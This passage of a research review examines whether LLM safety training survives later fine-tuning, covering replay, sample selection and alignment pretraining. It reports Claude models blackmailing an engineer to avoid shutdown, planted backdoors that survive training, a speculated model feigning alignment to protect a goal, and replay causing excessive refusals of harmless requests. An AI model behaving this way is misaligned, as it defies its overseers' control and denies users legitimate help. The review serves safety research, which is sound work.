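Other explanations require no pull toward an earlier stage. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of the safety damage from fine-tuning on harmless data to poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and reduced unsafe responses by choosing better ones. In *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, fine-tuned behavior became more fragile when the fine-tuning mix contained less pretraining data. The loss on the fine-tuning data then curved more sharply in the direction that later pretraining moved the weights, so the same movement did more damage.

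The branches that Lu and colleagues trained could help separate these explanations, but nobody has reported how varied the refusals of the web-text and safety-text branches were before DPO. If the safety-text branch's refusals were more varied, the rebound force could explain some of its advantage. If both branches' refusals were equally varied, the explanation would have to be the new data's driving force or the branches' internal connections.

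## Safety training that survived later stages and ways to make it last

In several recent experiments, most safety behavior survived later training, although that training may not have pushed against it very hard.

### Agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied models that act through software tools. The models were tested on tasks from ToolEmu, a 144-task benchmark in which another language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but dangerous to carry out carelessly. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. A released Qwen model guessed a dose and changed the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the new dose.

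An evaluator model scored each attempt for safety and helpfulness, each on a scale from 0 to 3. Plaut trained copies of four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO on pairs of attempts whose scores differed by at least 2. Some copies had one stage of training, for either safety or helpfulness, and others had both stages, in either order. Half of the tasks were used for training and the other half for testing. Each model's test scores came from a different evaluator than its training data, so a model couldn't do well just by learning one evaluator's quirks.

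Plaut measures how much of the safety gain lasts with

persistence = (safety after S then H − safety after H) / (safety after S − safety after H)

where S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. A value of 1 means that the helpfulness stage removed none of the gain, and 0 means that it removed all of it. For Llama 3.1 8B, safety was 1.50 after helpfulness training alone, 2.46 after safety training alone, and 2.39 after safety and then helpfulness training. Persistence was therefore (2.39 − 1.50) / (2.46 − 1.50), or 0.93.

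The persistence of safety through later helpfulness training averaged 84% over the four models at both values of β that Plaut tried (0.05 and 0.1), and single models ranged from 64% to 105%. By the same formula, the persistence of helpfulness through later safety training averaged only 11% at β = 0.05 and 4% at β = 0.1. The table shows scores at β = 0.05, averaged over the models and evaluators.

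| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None, as released | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Plaut raises another possible explanation, that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Plaut is skeptical but hasn't ruled it out, and the scores give it some support. Helpfulness training didn't make the released models any more helpful, possibly because their developers had already trained them to be helpful. But the safety-trained models had lost 0.74 points of helpfulness, so they had plenty of room to improve. The helpfulness stage recovered only 0.14 of those points, and safety fell by 0.15. If safety kept falling at that rate, recovering all of the lost helpfulness would lower safety by about 0.8 points, which is most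 of the original gain.

The low persistence of helpfulness also means less than it seems to, because helpfulness training produced no gain over the released models, so safety training had none to erase. Safety training lowered helpfulness to about the same level whether or not helpfulness training came first.

DPO also anchors the helpfulness stage to the safety-trained model. Plaut points out that the safety stage had the same kind of anchor and still changed the models much more. This gives good reason to doubt that the anchor explains the result, but the helpfulness pairs could still have been a weaker training signal. A better test would be to continue the helpfulness training until models with and without the safety stage were equally helpful, then compare their safety.

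The scores also give some evidence that the earlier stage changed how the later one affected safety. The same helpfulness training raised the safety scores of the released models by 0.13 and lowered those of the safety-trained models by 0.15. Part of this difference may arise because a high score has more room to fall.

### Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way pretraining text describes AI affects how a model behaves. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained them on another 50 billion. The models differed only in their text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed by a blocklist. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI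 systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

Each test question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles, but not those in questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any assistant training.

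| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which included safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This is good evidence of retention, but the safety examples in SFT and DPO mostly concerned harmful requests from users. They taught little about deception or seeking power, which the questions test, so they may have left the effects of pretraining mostly intact.

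Next, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 728 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of misaligned choices stayed about where they had been after DPO, which is the lack of elastic rebound mentioned earlier. The models that DPO and SFT had improved, such as the model with ordinary text, are the most informative here, since the model with aligned documents would have been aligned even if it had reverted to its pretrained state. But the test was mild, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining and the programming data came from the same collection as their SFT data.

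The documents also worked when they were added late. Models trained on them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after SFT and DPO, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on them only in a final billion tokens, half of which were aligned documents. A developer could therefore train an existing base model on them without repeating its pretraining.

General ability was slightly lower with the aligned documents. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 49% for the model trained on ordinary text, 45% with aligned documents throughout and 47% with aligned documents added late. Each condition had only one training run, so some of this gap could be chance. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

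### Constitutional documents for Claude

Anthropic has used a similar approach on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the Claude 4 models from blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario, which the models sometimes did to avoid being shut down. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, and that when the model acted as an agent with tools, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story.

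To change that expectation, they trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, a stage this report calls midtraining, and then applied ordinary SFT. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The rate was still falling as the document set approached 350 million tokens.

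The researchers then tested whether the improvement would last through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

- One had ordinary SFT and no constitutional documents.
- One had the documents and the same ordinary SFT.
- One had the documents and high-quality SFT on harmless behavior.
- One had the documents and SFT on questions about the model's values.

All four versions went through the same reinforcement learning. Those with constitutional documents kept their advantage on the blackmail test and similar tests, on questions about the constitution, and in an automated search for misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues report that the documents also interacted positively with reinforcement learning, giving a better final model. Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, because the other two also had different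 SFT data.

The reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the documents' effect would survive training unrelated to safety or opposed to it. In the earlier OpenAI experiment, most of the effect of such documents disappeared after reinforcement learning that did not target safety. The two experiments used different models and documents, but the target of the reinforcement learning is a plausible reason for the different results. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods might not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training environments encouraged that.

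### Safety judgments throughout pretraining

Developers can try to make safety last by changing pretraining, the safety training itself or the later stage. They can also repair the model afterward, for example by adding a safety vector. *GradShield* (2026) classifies defenses against fine-tuning in a similar way but does not include pretraining.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, changed pretraining the most. They are not the team behind *TRACE*. They split 100 billion tokens of educational web text into passages of about 100 words, used a small classifier to label each one "safe" or "unsafe", and inserted the label after the passage. After each "unsafe" label they added an end-of-text marker, so that the model would learn to stop when its own writing became harmful. The team pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the result and then used the same format in SFT.

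After benign fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model complied with almost no harmful requests when the researchers mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into the mathematics data and changed the prompt format so that the model had to begin with a verdict. Without these measures, it complied with 20.75% of harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could require both measures, but it couldn't impose them on people who download the weights.

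A model that learned to give verdicts only in SFT was also robust to benign fine-tuning, so the pretraining verdicts added little in that case. The pretraining verdicts helped more when the later data were harmful, and when an attacker wrote the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The table shows how often models continued such answers unsafely.

| Stages with verdicts | Unsafe answers |
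|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| SFT only | 17.7% |
| Pretraining and SFT | 7.5% |

Verdicts in pretraining had no benefit by themselves, but they lowered the rate by about 10 points when SFT also used verdicts. A test after ordinary SFT would have missed this benefit. Pretraining may have changed what the model learned from SFT. Alternatively, the model may have learned to judge text during pretraining, but ordinary SFT taught it an answer format in which it never used that skill.

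The model lost little general ability, averaging 46.8% on six benchmarks compared with 47.6% for a model without verdicts. It was also slightly more willing to help with ordinary requests. The main drawbacks are that a classifier has to run over the whole pretraining set and the model has to write a verdict after every passage of every answer.

Removing harmful text from pretraining is a simpler approach, but a model can infer harmful facts from harmless ones. Li and colleagues tested this by training small models on an artificial world of drugs and their effects. The models learned which effects each drug has, including harmful ones, but were supposed to refuse to name a drug that causes a given harm. After fine-tuning on harmless questions, a model that never saw such answers in pretraining still answered 43% of the harmful questions, compared with 2% for a model that also learned to give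 verdicts. Removing every mention of a harmful effect nearly solved the problem but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

Sam and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite harmful pages instead of removing them, and found no clear loss of ability. Models trained with this safety material from the start of pretraining averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, while models trained only on safe web text averaged 36.1%. Introducing the material earlier also made models less likely to refuse ordinary requests. The main drawback of this approach is therefore the work needed to produce the material.

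### More robust safety training

A developer who can't change pretraining can try to make the safety stage more durable. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) describes two methods that do this. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training, so that the model learns to give safe answers even when later training shifts those representations. Booster adds a term to the loss that weakens the effect of harmful changes to the weights. Both resemble the sharpness-aware training that reduced forgetting in the experiments by Watts and colleagues. However, they were designed mainly to counter harmful fine-tuning data, so they may not help when harmless data causes the damage.

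In *Beyond Safe Data*, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone reduced unsafe answers from 64.2% to 17.7%. This approach doesn't require labeling the pretraining text, but the model still has to write safety verdicts in its answers. The SFT-only model caught 80% of unsafe answers, compared with 91% for the model that had seen verdicts in pretraining. Under harmful fine-tuning, the SFT-only model quickly stopped giving verdicts.

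Better training examples may also help. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which it declined to misbehave in scenarios much like those used to test it. This reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. They also tried conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of these worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the tests.

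The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude compared each answer with the constitution and rewrote it. Skipping this step raised the misbehavior rate from about 1% to 19%. Each example therefore requires several rounds of writing and revision by a capable model. These results concern generalization to new situations and don't show that the better examples' effects would survive later fine-tuning.

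Changing the training algorithm may not be enough to make refusals robust. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports fragile refusals in models aligned with both SFT and DPO. It recommends spreading safety constraints more deeply through the network but does not test a training method that does so.

### Choosing which examples to train on

During the later stage, a developer can leave out the examples that most damage safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* proposes a method based on the idea that examples with large gradients cause the most reversion. For each batch, the method discards examples with unusually high or low loss, computes the gradient size for each remaining example, and trains on those closest to the median, which make up about a fifth of the batch.

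Examples with large gradients were often short-answer questions, because safety-trained assistants tend to answer at length and the answers in the training data were only a few words long. Harmless quiz questions can therefore cause large updates.

The researchers trained three models on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages. O-LoRA is an existing method that keeps the updates for different tasks perpendicular.

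| Later training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Training on about as many randomly selected examples protected the models much less than the new method did, so the benefit doesn't come only from training on less data. Simply limiting the size of each update also helped little, lowering the rate for Qwen2.5 to 31.2%. On Llama, the results varied so widely across stages and seeds that the advantage over O-LoRA is uncertain.

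Average accuracy on the new tasks was about the same as when training on all examples for Llama, and higher for the two Qwen models. The main drawback is that the method needs 51% more computation, because it computes a separate gradient for each example. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead lowered the success rate of harmful requests further, to 8.4% for Qwen2.5, but reduced task accuracy by about a point.

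### Replaying safety examples

Replay is more direct, because it mixes safety examples into the later data. A small share of examples can have a large effect, as the contrary ones did in the dispatcher experiment. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "replay".

They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on programming, summarizing German news, and answering science questions, in different orders. For each task, they mixed 5,000 training examples with the same 500 stored ones. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looks harmful with a helpful answer. In supervised replay, the model learned to imitate the stored answers, while in distillation it learned to match the logits that the original model gave for those answers. They tested each method alone, both together,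 and neither.

The table shows the average results for Mistral, in percentage points relative to the original model.

| Method | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised replay | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| Distillation | −5.4 | +5.1 |

Supervised replay made the model refuse far more harmful requests than it had before fine-tuning, but also far more harmless ones, even though 30% of the stored examples taught it to help. The original model had already handled every stored request correctly, so the extra refusals came from how the model generalized from those examples. Distillation kept the model's behavior close to the original. Llama followed the same pattern, and combining the methods reduced the excess refusals.

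Distillation is better at preserving existing safety behavior, while supervised replay amounts to a new round of safety training, so the choice depends on the goal. Scores on the new tasks were similar either way, so a developer couldn't tell from them that the model had started refusing many legitimate requests. The researchers didn't vary the number of stored examples, and a smaller set might have caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

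They also measured the direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. In Mistral, supervised replay rotated this direction more than distillation did, yet the model became safer by the usual test. In Llama, refusals after supervised replay mostly survived when the researchers removed the direction. A method that protects one internal direction, like the earlier attempt to block movement along a reversion direction, may therefore miss other ways a model can produce or lose refusals.

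Replay needs safety data, and a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model often doesn't have the developer's. *GR-SAP* (2026) has the model generate substitute examples, then filters the requests and revises the answers. Fine-tuning with these examples produced fewer harmful responses than ordinary fine-tuning, with comparable performance on the new task. Generating and checking the examples takes extra work, and any gaps in the model's ability to identify harmful content could carry over into them.

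### Flaws that last as well

Methods that make safety training last could also preserve its mistakes. In Plaut's experiment, the safety-trained agents kept most of their safety but also most of their loss of helpfulness. Similarly, a model trained by distillation to match its earlier outputs will tend to keep complying with any harmful requests it already answered.

More serious flaws can also persist. Li and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), in which planted backdoors survived SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary safety tests may never reveal it.

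Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining was less misaligned after SFT and DPO than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that knowing more about bad behavior may have made that behavior easier for later training to target. But when similar documents appeared only late in training, some of the added misalignment lasted through SFT and DPO.

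Tice and colleagues also discuss a more speculative danger, in which a model acquires an unwanted goal early in assistant training and then pretends to be aligned so that later training won't change that goal. They propose that a model whose pretraining already favors the intended values would be less likely to acquire such a goal. Their experiments don't test this, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models they used were probably not capable of such deception.
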